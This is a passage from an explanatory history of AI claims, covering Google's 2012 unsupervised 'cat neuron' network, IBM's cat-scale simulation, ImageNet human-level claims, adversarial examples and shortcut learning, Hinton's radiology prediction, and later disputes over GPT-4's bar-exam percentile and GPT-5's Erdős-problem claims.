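The alternation of filtering and pooling goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of cat vision. Yann LeCun's digit readers applied one small set of weights at every position in the image. Le and colleagues gave each position its own weights, for a total of about a billion, compared with around 10 million in other large networks of the time.

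The researchers split each copy of the network across 169 machines. They trained five copies at once, each on a fifth of the pictures, and the copies shared their weight changes through central servers. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) presents the software, DistBelief, as a general tool for training large networks.

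### Learning without labels

NETtalk could learn only because people had supplied the correct sound for every letter. The Google network was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its own input. The correct output for each picture is the picture itself, so nobody has to supply it. Training looked for the weights that made this total as small as possible:

Σᵢ ( ‖*W₂W₁*ᵀ*x*⁽ⁱ⁾ − *x*⁽ⁱ⁾‖² + *λ* Σⱼ √(*ε* + *Hⱼ*(*W₁*ᵀ*x*⁽ⁱ⁾)²) )

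Here *x*⁽ⁱ⁾ is the *i*-th picture, written as a list of numbers. The weights *W₁* turn it into the signals of the filter units, and the weights *W₂* turn those signals back into a picture. The first term is the squared difference between the rebuilt picture and the original.

Suppose a picture has only two pixels and the network has one hidden unit. The unit outputs the average of the two brightnesses, and the network assigns that value to both pixels. It rebuilds the picture (3, 3) perfectly but turns (3, 1) into (2, 2), with a squared error of 1² + 1² = 2. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar brightness, so this unit would do well on average. Reducing the error therefore pushes the weights towards whatever regularities the pictures contain.

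The second term penalizes the use of many units at once. *Hⱼ* holds the fixed weights of pooling unit *j*, *ε* is a small constant that can be ignored here, and *λ*, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how much the term counts. If two pooling units have signals of 2 and 0, the penalty is proportional to 2. If the same activity is spread evenly, both signals are √2 and the penalty is proportional to about 2.8. The penalty is therefore lower when a few units respond strongly and the rest stay quiet. A unit that is active for only a few pictures may detect something those pictures have in common.

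Each of the three stages had its own version of this loss function, and training reduced their sum. The formula does not refer to cats or faces, but cats were common enough on YouTube, and similar enough to one another, that a unit that responded to them helped reduce that sum.

### How the researchers found the cat neuron

The trained network had a great many units, and the researchers needed labelled pictures to find out what they responded to. For cats, they put together 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 pictures taken at random from the ImageNet benchmark. They recorded every unit's lowest and highest signal on these pictures and tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds in between. At each threshold, they counted how many pictures the unit would classify correctly if a signal above the threshold meant "cat". The "cat neuron" is the unit that classified the most pictures correctly at its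 best threshold. They found units for human faces and human bodies in the same way.

About 35% of the pictures in each test showed the target object, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 64.8% of the time.

| Test | Always "no" | Best unit, untrained network | Best simple filter | Best unit after training | Margin over "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces | 64.8% | 67.0% | 74.0% | 81.7% | 16.9 points |
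| Human bodies | 64.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 76.7% | 11.9 points |
| Cat faces | 64.8% | 66.0% | 67.8% | 74.8% | 10.0 points |

The paper also gives slightly different figures for bodies (76.8%) and cats (74.6%). The simple filter was the best of 100,000 patches that the researchers cut from the training pictures and compared directly with each test picture.

Always answering "no" gets 10,000 of the 28,409 pictures wrong. The cat neuron got about 7,160 wrong, a little over a quarter fewer. As with the invented deer detector, accuracy alone does not determine how many cats the neuron found. It could have found about 2,800 of the 10,000 cats with no false alarms, or all of them with about 7,160 false alarms. Always answering "no" would also be more accurate on ordinary collections of pictures, where cats are rarer.

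The researchers used the same labelled pictures to choose the unit, set its threshold and report its score. The network had not trained on those pictures, but the score was not fully held out, because the best of many units will look good partly by luck. Le and colleagues picked the untrained network's best unit in the same way, and it beat answering "no" every time by only 1.2 points on cats, so most of the trained network's ten-point margin came from training.

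A more serious worry is that the cat faces and the other pictures came from different collections, so a unit might have picked up some difference in how people had taken or cropped the photographs. The face test has the same weakness, but there the researchers ran a control. They removed every training picture in which the face-detection program found a face, then trained the network again. The best score fell from 81.7% to 72.5%, about what a simple filter achieved, so the face unit depended on the network having processed faces. They reported no such control for cats. In the body test, where both kinds of picture came from the same collection, the margin was still about 12 points.

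Computing power alone does not explain the result either. Le and colleagues also ran three rival methods on 1,000 machines for three days, and none scored above 68.5% on cats.

### The picture of a cat

After training the network, Le and colleagues computed the blurred cat face that accompanied most of the coverage, rather than taking it from a video. They searched for the picture that would make the cat neuron respond most strongly, considering only pictures whose squared pixel values add up to 1. Without such a limit, increasing the contrast could keep raising the neuron's response.

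For a unit that only adds up weighted inputs, it is easy to find the input of length 1 that produces the strongest signal. If the weights are 3 and 4, that input is (0.6, 0.8), which has the same proportions as the weights and gives a signal of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. The input (1, 0) gives only 3. This shortcut doesn't work with nine layers, so the researchers worked in small steps. A program calculated how the signal would change with each pixel, moved all the pixels slightly in the direction that raised the signal, scaled the picture back to length 1 and repeated the process.

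The researchers acknowledged that the method can stop at a picture that is better than similar pictures but not the best of all, so they also looked at the test pictures that had excited each unit most. Both checks support the view that the unit responded to cat faces, but they don't show how reliably it ignored everything else. With an accuracy of 74.8%, it made many mistakes.

### A 70% improvement

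The experiment's other result concerned ImageNet, which at the time had about 22,000 categories. Here the researchers did use labels. They began with a network that had learned from unlabelled YouTube and ImageNet pictures, added an output for each category, and trained it on half of the labelled ImageNet pictures. According to the conference version of the paper, Le and colleagues needed 2,000 machines for a week. On the other half of the pictures, the network named the right category 15.8% of the time. The best earlier result was 9.3%. The advertised improvement of 70% is the gain divided by the old score:

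(15.8 − 9.3) / 9.3 = 6.5 / 9.3 ≈ 0.70

The same change can sound much smaller when described as a 6.5-percentage-point rise in accuracy, or as a 7% relative fall in mistakes, from 90.7% to 84.2%. All of these descriptions are correct, but a reader who hears only "70%" may well picture a system that is usually right, when this one was wrong on more than four pictures in five.

But 15.8% was a much better score than it sounds. Random guessing would be right less than 0.005% of the time, and ImageNet lists many closely related kinds of animals and objects separately, so a near miss counts as a mistake.

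Le and colleagues also trained the same network from scratch on the labelled pictures alone, to see what the unlabelled ones had added.

| Method | About 10,000 categories | About 22,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| Large network, labelled pictures only | 16.1% | 13.6% |
| Large network, unlabelled pictures first | 19.2% | 15.8% |

On the test with 22,000 categories, the large network gained 4.3 of the 6.5 points without any training on unlabelled pictures. The method that made the headlines therefore accounted for about a third of the improvement. On the smaller version of the test, the network fell just short of the earlier record without unlabelled pictures and beat it with them. Training on unlabelled pictures added two or three points in both cases.

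### From the paper to the newspapers

The *New York Times* put the story on the front page of its business section. In *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000*, Markoff (2012) wrote that Google's scientists had begun working on "a simulation of the human brain", turned it loose on the internet, and found that it "taught itself to recognize cats". He reported that the network had roughly doubled the accuracy of earlier efforts on a list of 20,000 items. The actual factor was 1.7, and the article did not give the network's accuracy.

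"Taught itself" fairly describes the training, which used no labels, but it leaves out that people then used 10,000 labelled cat faces to find the unit and set its threshold. Without those labels, nobody could have used the network to pick out cats, because nothing showed which of its thousands of signals responded to them. Jeff Dean of Google, one of the project's leaders, told Markoff that the network "basically invented the concept of a cat". He added that there were probably other units for side views of cats. But a person who has the concept knows that the front and the side belong to the same animal, and the experiment tested only whether a unit responded to cat faces.

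The other leader, Andrew Ng of Stanford, was more careful. He called the comparison between the network's weights and the brain's synapses "loose and frankly awful". He said it would be fantastic if existing algorithms only needed to be bigger, but his gut feeling was that "we still don't quite have the right algorithm yet". Markoff printed both remarks, along with the researchers' estimate that the human visual cortex was a million times larger than their network.

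He also reported that David Bader, a computing specialist at Georgia Tech, thought it might be possible to model the full human visual cortex before the end of the decade. The researchers estimated that this would take about 10¹⁵ connections. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in 2020, had 175 billion weights, nearly 6,000 times fewer. Bader's forecast was too early, even though it concerned only size.

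Google's announcement was lively but mostly accurate. In *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, Dean and Ng (2012) asked readers to imagine the network as a very small "newborn brain" shown YouTube for a week. They wrote that it had "discovered" what a cat looked like, using quotation marks around the verb, and noted that an adult brain had around 100 trillion connections. But they reported the 70% improvement without the figure of 15.8%, and they credited it to unlabelled data, although the control in the research paper shows that most of it came from elsewhere.

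Later accounts made broader claims. Datamation's *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* reported that the network had taught itself to recognise cats and 19,999 other items "with surprising accuracy". The network learned those categories from labelled pictures and was usually wrong about them. History of Information's *A Large Scale Neural Network Connecting 16,000 Computers Appears to Emulate Activity* misreads 15.8%, the share of pictures classified correctly, as a share of the categories, and concludes that the system recognised 3,200 items. The abstract of a conference talk, MLconf's *Key ideas that enabled scaling deep learning algorithms*, says that the network could learn abstract concepts "in a much more general manner than previously demonstrated", although the paper had tested the network's units on faces, bodies and cats.

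Rosenblatt himself had published a bolder claim in 1958 than the one the newspaper attributed to him. The claims in the 2012 paper, by contrast, stayed close to the evidence, and one of the project's leaders publicly warned against the comparison with the brain. The exaggeration in 2012 came mainly from describing the work in terms of brains and concepts, and from repeating a percentage without the number it was based on.

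### A cheaper copy and a different winner

A year later a Stanford group that included Ng repeated the experiment on three machines. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, linked graphics processors with fast connections and trained a similar network with 1.8 billion weights in a few days. The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013) cites an estimate by *Wired* that Google's equipment had cost about $1 million and the new system about $20,000.

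They then trained a network about six times larger on 16 machines, and it did worse.

| Best unit for | Always "no" | 1.8 billion weights | 11.2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces | 64.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Upper bodies | 64.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | 64.7% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

The smaller network confirms the main finding, since it also developed units for faces, bodies and cats without labels. The two projects were not fully independent, because Ng worked on both and Quoc Le, the original paper's first author, helped with the second. The larger network is evidence that size alone was not enough. Coates and colleagues wrote that they had not found a combination of algorithm and design that gave much better results without labels, which supports Ng's gut feeling from the year before.

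By then a different approach had overtaken both. In the autumn of 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won ImageNet's annual competition with a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet. The competition used 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million labelled training pictures, and a program could make five guesses for each picture. All five of the Toronto entry's guesses were wrong on 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

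AlexNet had about 60 million weights, compared with the Google network's billion, and it trained on two graphics cards in less than a week. It learned from labels throughout and used LeCun's shared weights, which Le and colleagues had deliberately given up. Both teams tested their networks on ImageNet's older set of about 10,000 categories, using half the pictures for training. AlexNet's single best guess was right for 32.6% of the remaining pictures, and the Google network's for 19.2%.

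Part of the difference came from better ways of training. Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a blog post by a Google employee from the week of the cat announcement, mentions a talk in which Hinton had just presented "dropout". This technique, which AlexNet used, switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them and is less likely to memorise its examples. In November LeCun told the *New York Times* that such a jump in accuracy was "very rare indeed" (Markoff, 2012, *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*).

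For the next several years, researchers working on image recognition mostly followed AlexNet and trained on labelled pictures. The Google employee concluded from the cat experiment that computing power had become the main limit on machine learning, after two decades in which faster machines had made little difference. This was too simple, because AlexNet used only two graphics cards and showed that a better design could do more with far less computing power, but it was a good guide to the following decade.

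The experiment also showed that networks could learn useful things from unlabelled data. Language models later used this idea on a far larger scale. They learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text, so, as with the autoencoder, the data already contain the correct answer. Dean and Ng had said that Google was extending its large networks to language, among other areas.

### IBM's cat-scale simulation

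Comparing the size of a network to that of a brain had already caused a public quarrel three years earlier. On 18 November 2009, IBM announced a simulation with about a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, more than in a cat's cortex. *The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) describes the simulation, which ran on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors. Unlike the units in Google's network, its neurons sent out brief pulses, or "spikes", as real neurons do. The work was part of a DARPA programme to design chips modelled on the brain.

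The simulation did not do anything that a cat does. Dharmendra Modha, who led the project, wrote on his website that "the cat (-scale simulation) does not chase the rat", and that neuroscience could not yet explain how to wire up a system that thinks (Modha, 2009). In one demonstration, the researchers fed in the IBM logo and watched activity spread through the simulated cortex, but Modha pointed out that the simulator was not learning the logo. The evidence for the simulation's realism was that its waves of activity resembled recordings from real brains.

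IBM was less careful in its press release (2009), which presented the work as progress towards a computer that "simulates and emulates the brain's abilities" for perception, action and cognition, and called the simulation "near real-time". According to Modha's page, it ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time, so one second of brain activity took about two to 17 minutes to simulate. Some outlets then took the simulation's size as a measure of its ability. VentureBeat (2009) wrote that the computer's intelligence approached "the smarts of a cat". Discover's *IBM's Billion-Neuron Simulation Can Match a Cat's Brainpower* said it had more brainpower than a cat and wrongly credited an algorithm called BlueMatter, a separate program for mapping connections in the human brain.

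Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne who led a rival project called Blue Brain, wrote an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer. Burt (2009), in *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*, reports that he called the announcement a hoax and a PR stunt. He objected that IBM had used "point neurons", which reduce each cell to a simple equation, with no branches and no detailed model of the channels that carry electrical signals. In his view, they left out 99.999% of the brain, according to The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009).

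Markram was right that a count of neurons and synapses does not make a cat's brain, but his charge of a hoax was unfair because the paper's claims concerned the scale of the computation. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that Modha corrected every journalist who called it a cat brain. The paper had won the Gordon Bell Prize for high-performance computing, and specialists were impressed that the team had divided the work so evenly among so many processors. The same article notes that nobody could yet simulate even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water. The simulation had no task, and therefore no score or baseline, so it provided no evidence of ability. The cat neuron's ten-point margin, though modest, did measure something the network could do.

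Modha predicted that a human-scale simulation in nearly real time might become possible in 2019, on a supercomputer that could do a billion billion calculations a second. The first machine officially ranked at that speed, Frontier in Tennessee, arrived in 2022. Markram had announced in 2009 that it was possible to build a human brain "and we can do it in 10 years", according to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, but by 2019 nobody had built a human brain or a cat brain. A second Scientific American commentary, *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, objected that Markram's project, too, had no well-defined test of success.

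## How far image recognition carried beyond its tests

After AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012, error rates fell so quickly that by early 2015 companies were announcing scores better than a person's. The human score came mainly from one volunteer who had labelled 1,500 pictures. Over the next few years, researchers created pictures and test sets that the competition had not covered, and the same kinds of network did much worse on them.

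### The person behind the human score

The competition's error rate is the share of pictures for which none of a program's five guesses matched the official label. The figures up to 2014 come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), and the later ones from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Pictures wrong after five guesses |
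|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

AlexNet's better-known score of 15.3% came from entries that also trained on extra pictures.

In February 2015 a Microsoft team in Beijing reported an error rate of 4.94%, just below the human figure of 5.1%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) called it the first result to surpass human-level performance on this challenge, but *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits ResNet, which came later the same year. Google soon reported 4.82% in *Batch Normalization* (2015), and the Chinese search company Baidu reported 4.58%, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu supercomputer beats Google and Microsoft in image recognition test*. Baidu then admitted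 that it had broken the challenge's rules. The organisers said its results should not be compared directly with the others, according to an update to MIT Technology Review's *Baidu's Artificial-Intelligence Supercomputer Beats Google at Image Recognition* (2015).

Russakovsky and colleagues had based the human error rate on two people. For each test picture, each person picked five categories from a list of all 1,000, shown with 13 example pictures per category. The first person practised on 500 pictures, then labelled 1,500 at about one a minute and got 5.1% wrong. The companies compared their networks with this result. The second person practised on only 100 pictures, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong.

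With 1,500 pictures, chance could move the first person's score by about 1.1 percentage points either way, so their true error rate could be anywhere from 4.0% to 6.2%. All three companies' results fall inside that range. Microsoft's 4.94% came from six networks combined, and its best single network had an error rate of 5.71%. In early 2015, it would have been fair to say that the best systems had matched one well-practised person.

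The person and GoogLeNet also made different kinds of mistakes. ImageNet has more than 120 categories of dog, and 28 of the person's roughly 76 errors came from confusing similar breeds or species. Another 18 occurred because the person didn't know the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet rarely confused breeds, but it missed 22 objects because they were small or thin, such as an ant on a stem. The person missed none for that reason. GoogLeNet also had trouble with photo filters, paintings and plush toys. The test therefore gave more weight to knowledge of dog breeds, which few people have, than to things almost everybody can do.

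Kaiming He and colleagues similarly wrote that their result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects. Microsoft's own announcement included the same warning. Jian Sun, who worked on the system, explained in Eckel's *Microsoft Researchers' Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone* that people easily tell a sheep from a cow, while computers did better at telling one breed of sheep from another. The phrase "human-level performance" in the paper's title could easily be read as a broader claim than the researchers made.

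In 2015, Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that 0.3% of the official labels were wrong, but later work suggests the share is much higher. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation pictures, which researchers use for testing, and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the pictures contained objects from more than one category. The competition's own test pictures were labelled through the same process. If their labels were about as bad, SENet could have reached its 2.25% error rate only by including the wrong official label among its five guesses for roughly one picture in ten. Those guesses could also have included the right answer, but with that many wrong labels, a difference of a few tenths of a point doesn't show who is better at recognising images.

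### Pictures chosen to fool a network

A held-out test set measures average performance on pictures that nobody selected to be difficult. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues instead searched for the small change to a picture that would most increase a network's error. They found changes that a person could hardly see but that made the network give the wrong answer. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different pictures, so the weakness was not an accident of one training run.

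Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the problem to the weighted sums, Σ *wᵢxᵢ*, inside the network. Suppose someone raises every input with a positive weight by a tiny amount *ε* and lowers every input with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change then pushes the sum in the same direction, and the total change is

*ε* Σ |*wᵢ*|

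This shift grows with the number of inputs. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, every weight has a size of 0.01 and *ε* is 0.004 (about one step on the usual scale of 256 levels), the sum moves by about 6. In the smooth units described earlier, a rise in the sum from −3 to 3 changes the signal from about 0.05 to 0.95. Random changes of the same size would typically move the sum by only about 0.016, because they mostly cancel out. A network that copes well with grainy photographs can therefore still fail on one that looks perfect.

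In October 2017 labsix, a group of MIT students, showed a photograph of a tabby cat that Google's InceptionV3 network classified as guacamole. Ordinary adversarial examples tend to stop working when someone rotates or otherwise transforms the picture. The group's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017) described a method for making solid objects that fooled a network from any viewpoint.

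Adversarial images hardly ever occur unless somebody makes them, so they don't affect a network's score on ordinary photographs. They matter for systems that people have a reason to cheat, and they show that a network can agree with people on nearly every test picture while relying on something quite different from what people use. Researchers have proposed many defences, but the problem is still open (see *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, 2026).

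### Texture, backgrounds and new photographs

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested what the networks were relying on by showing networks and people pictures that combined the outline of one thing with the surface of another. People mostly went by the outline. In the best-known example, a cat has the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet gave "Indian elephant" a score of 63.9%, "indri" (a kind of lemur) 26.4% and "black swan" 9.6%, which left about 0.1% for all the other categories, including all the cat categories.

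A hint of this appeared in 2014. When Russakovsky and colleagues took the best competition result for each category, average accuracy was 90.5% for objects without texture and 94.6% for objects with a little texture.

The bias was not built into the network's design. Geirhos and Michaelis repainted the training pictures in various artistic styles, so that an object's surface no longer indicated its category. A network with the same architecture then learned to use shape. It also became more accurate and handled distorted pictures better.

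For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. The networks' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test than on the old one, but their ranking stayed nearly the same. The old scores were therefore too high as estimates of accuracy, though still useful for choosing between networks.

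Wrong labels caused some of the networks' apparent errors on the new set. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of its 10,000 pictures are mislabelled. The original set has many wrong labels too, so we can't tell from this estimate how much of the fall they explain.

Andrei Barbu and colleagues published a harsher test, ObjectNet, in 2019. They had people photograph household objects in unusual positions, from odd angles and against varied backgrounds. ObjectNet shares 113 categories with ImageNet, and its licence forbids using the pictures to adjust a network. Networks' performance was about 40% to 45% lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

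Ali Borji objected to this measurement in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) because networks designed to name a single object had been given whole cluttered scenes. When he cut out the object and showed it alone, the networks did substantially better, according to *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021). His correction to the measurement is fair, but it does not show that the networks recognised objects as people do, since a person can find the chair in an untidy room without someone first cutting it out.

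### Shortcut learning

Many of these failures have a common cause, which researchers call shortcut learning. Suppose a training set contains 500 cats and 500 elephants, all with their normal skin. A rule based on outline and a rule based on texture would both classify every picture correctly. Training only reduces the number of errors, so it doesn't favor either rule, and the network will tend to learn whichever is easier. Both rules would also score 100% on a held-out test set from the same source, so only a picture like the cat with elephant skin can show which one the network learned.

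The chest drain in the X-rays and the roadside grass that ALVINN steered by were shortcuts of this kind. A picture's background can also be a shortcut. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency* cites experiments in which networks could still predict an object's category after researchers had removed the object from the picture.

Shortcut learning explains the texture results well, along with much of the drop in accuracy on ObjectNet. It explains the drop on Recht's test set less well, because he and his colleagues had copied the original procedure, so most shortcuts should still have worked. It may not be needed to explain adversarial examples, because many small changes to an image would add up to a large effect even in a network that had learned sensible features.

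### The network that learned the weather

People have long explained this danger with a story about tanks. The army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network classifies all the training photographs correctly, as well as a second set that the researchers had kept back, but it fails on new ones. Someone then notices that the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and those without on cloudy days, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

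The tank experiment probably never happened. Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected dozens of versions of the story and found that they differ on almost everything, including the decade, the country, the number of photographs and whether the tanks came with sun or cloud. In the version Marvin Minsky told in 2011, the two rolls of film had been developed differently, and the weather played no part. No version can be traced to a report of the experiment. jefftk, in *Detecting Tanks*, had earlier traced the story to a 1992 article by Hubert Dreyfus, the critic of symbolic AI, and his brother Stuart. They called it a "legend", but Hubert dropped the word when he retold the story in a book that year.

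Gwern found a likely origin for the tank story in the early 1960s. Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall, at the electronics company Philco-Ford, built a layered recognition system that looked for tanks in aerial photographs. It worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk on such a system at about that time and suggesting afterward that it had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have tested his suggestion, but later retellings presented it as a finding. It was probably wrong if the talk was about Kanal and Randall's system, because their method removed overall brightness from the pictures before classifying them.

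The story is therefore not evidence about neural networks, although it describes a real kind of failure. Gwern also argues that such failures are neither common nor very serious, because networks usually keep much of their accuracy on new collections of pictures. The wildlife-camera study supports the claim about accuracy, but not the claim that the failures are minor. The error rate roughly doubled at new locations, which is far from the total failure in the story but would still be serious for anyone relying on the results.

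### What had changed by 2026

Volkov and colleagues also used their relabelling to compare ten newer systems, including EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, and GPT-5.4, a general model from OpenAI that handles both text and pictures. Each system made one guess per picture, which counted as correct if it matched any of the picture's correct labels.

| Pictures with one labelled category | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 |
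|---|---|---|
| All | 91.5% | 77.9% |
| Original label was right | 96.9% | 80.9% |
| Original label was wrong | 35.6% | 46.1% |
| Toys, drawings and other depictions | 87.3% | 75.6% |
| Text in the picture identifies the object | 95.4% | 87.3% |

EVA-02 was far ahead of GPT-5.4 overall, but GPT-5.4 did better on pictures whose original label was wrong. EVA-02 had probably learned some of the habits of the people who labelled ImageNet, so part of its lead on the old test came from predicting how they would label a picture rather than from recognising what it showed. If those pictures had only been harder, both systems should have done worse on them, and EVA-02 should have stayed ahead.

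In 2014, GoogLeNet struggled with depictions of objects, such as paintings and toys, and with objects that can be identified only by reading a word on them. Both weaknesses have since shrunk. GPT-5.4 lost 2.3 points on depictions, which could be chance with only 410 pictures, while EfficientNetV2, another network trained on ImageNet labels, lost 9.8. Where text identified the object, GPT-5.4 gained 9.5 points and EfficientNetV2 lost 6.7. Volkov and colleagues attribute the improvement to training on pictures together with language. Despite GPT-5.4's small loss on depictions, EVA-02 still recognised more of them.

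The gap on ObjectNet has also narrowed, though the evidence is indirect. Researchers looking for labelling errors compared GPT-5.4 with SigLIP2-g, a network trained on pictures and their captions. The two systems gave the same answer for 11,916 of ObjectNet's 18,574 pictures, and 91% of those answers matched the label, so each system was right on at least 58% of the whole set. SigLIP2-g scored 86.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 72.5% on ImageNet's original labels, which means their accuracy fell by at most about 28 and 14 points respectively on ObjectNet. Both systems learned from enormous collections of web data, which may have included some of the test pictures.

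Image-recognition models still depend on an object's surroundings. When Volkov and colleagues cropped each picture tightly around one object, EVA-02's score fell from 91.4% to 58.0%. Gemma 4, a general model from Google, fell from 75.4% to 59.7%, slightly above EVA-02's score. Some of the crops were tiny, and people would have found those hard too. When the crops included more background, EVA-02 recovered to 77.8%, still nearly 14 points below its score on full pictures.

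Human judgment is no longer a simple standard for measuring image recognition. In an earlier study by the same group, trained annotators reviewed difficult pictures on which they had disagreed with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They accepted the model's answer, or added it to their own, about half the time.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's three creators, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." He said it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down, according to The Decoder.

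The time limit was looser than most accounts suggest. In the slightly paraphrased version in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, Hinton added that it might be ten years, but that there were plenty of radiologists already. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) gives a firmer limit of ten years "at most". The five-year date passed in 2021, and the ten-year date falls in November 2026.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, remembers that nobody on stage objected, including two other leading researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton. He separates Hinton's prediction that networks would read scans better than radiologists from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice also rested on the assumptions that reading scans was nearly the whole job, that hospitals would adopt the networks quickly, and that cheaper readings would not lead doctors to order many more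 scans. Radiologists also carry out procedures guided by images and advise other doctors, and an ImageNet score is no evidence that a network can do either.

Hospitals have mostly used AI to help radiologists. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) reports that a tool the radiologist Theodora Potretzke helped develop at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota saves her 15 to 30 minutes each time she examines a kidney image. A Swedish trial of breast screening, which published its first results in 2023, provides stronger evidence. It randomly assigned about 80,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a system in which a program decided whether a scan needed one radiologist or two. The second method found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1, and reduced the number of readings by 44%, though a radiologist still read every scan.

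Demand for radiologists has since grown. The Mayo Clinic had 400 by 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Mayo may not be typical, but the American College of Radiology also expected the national supply to grow by 26% over the next 30 years. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, which does not suggest a surplus. If medical schools and hospitals had followed Hinton's advice in 2016, patients would now be waiting longer for their results.

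In May 2025, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, as AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports. He now expects a combination of AI and a radiologist to interpret most medical images. The Swedish trial supports him on the direction. His claim to have meant only image analysis fits his 2016 prediction, but it doesn't excuse his advice, which was about people's careers.

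## Claims for large language models and what independent checks found

The networks Hinton had in mind in 2016 could only choose among categories their developers had fixed in advance, and a perceptron's response unit could only fire or stay silent. A large language model has no such list. People describe a task in words, and the model may answer with a legal essay, a computer program or a mathematical proof. One network can therefore attempt thousands of tasks that would once each have needed a separate machine, which has narrowed part of the old gap, the step from one task to others. But this breadth also makes it easier to overstate what a model can do. People may take a mark in a law exam as evidence that it can do lawyers' work, even though its training text may have contained the exam's questions or others very like them.

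### A bar exam and ten Erdős problems

When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the American licensing test for lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that this percentile seemed to come from a February sitting in Illinois, where many candidates had already failed in July and scores tend to be low. He compared GPT-4's score, 298 out of 400, with the scores of other groups.

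| Comparison group | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates, as OpenAI reported | about 90 | not reported |
| July candidates | below 69 | about 48 |
| First-time candidates | about 62 | about 42 |
| Candidates who passed | about 48 | about 15 |

GPT-4 still passed the bar exam if the essay marks were right, but Martínez had reason to doubt them because the graders had not followed the official procedure. Compared with first-time candidates, it scored somewhat above average overall, not in the top 10% as claimed, and below average on the essays, the part of the exam closest to what lawyers do.

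In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and had made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published work that he had missed, and Weil deleted the post.

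The search was useful because papers on the same problem are often in different fields that use different terms. The mathematician Terence Tao considered this kind of help the most immediate benefit of AI in mathematics. However, the search was not evidence that GPT-5 could prove anything new.

### Mathematics overtakes the doubts

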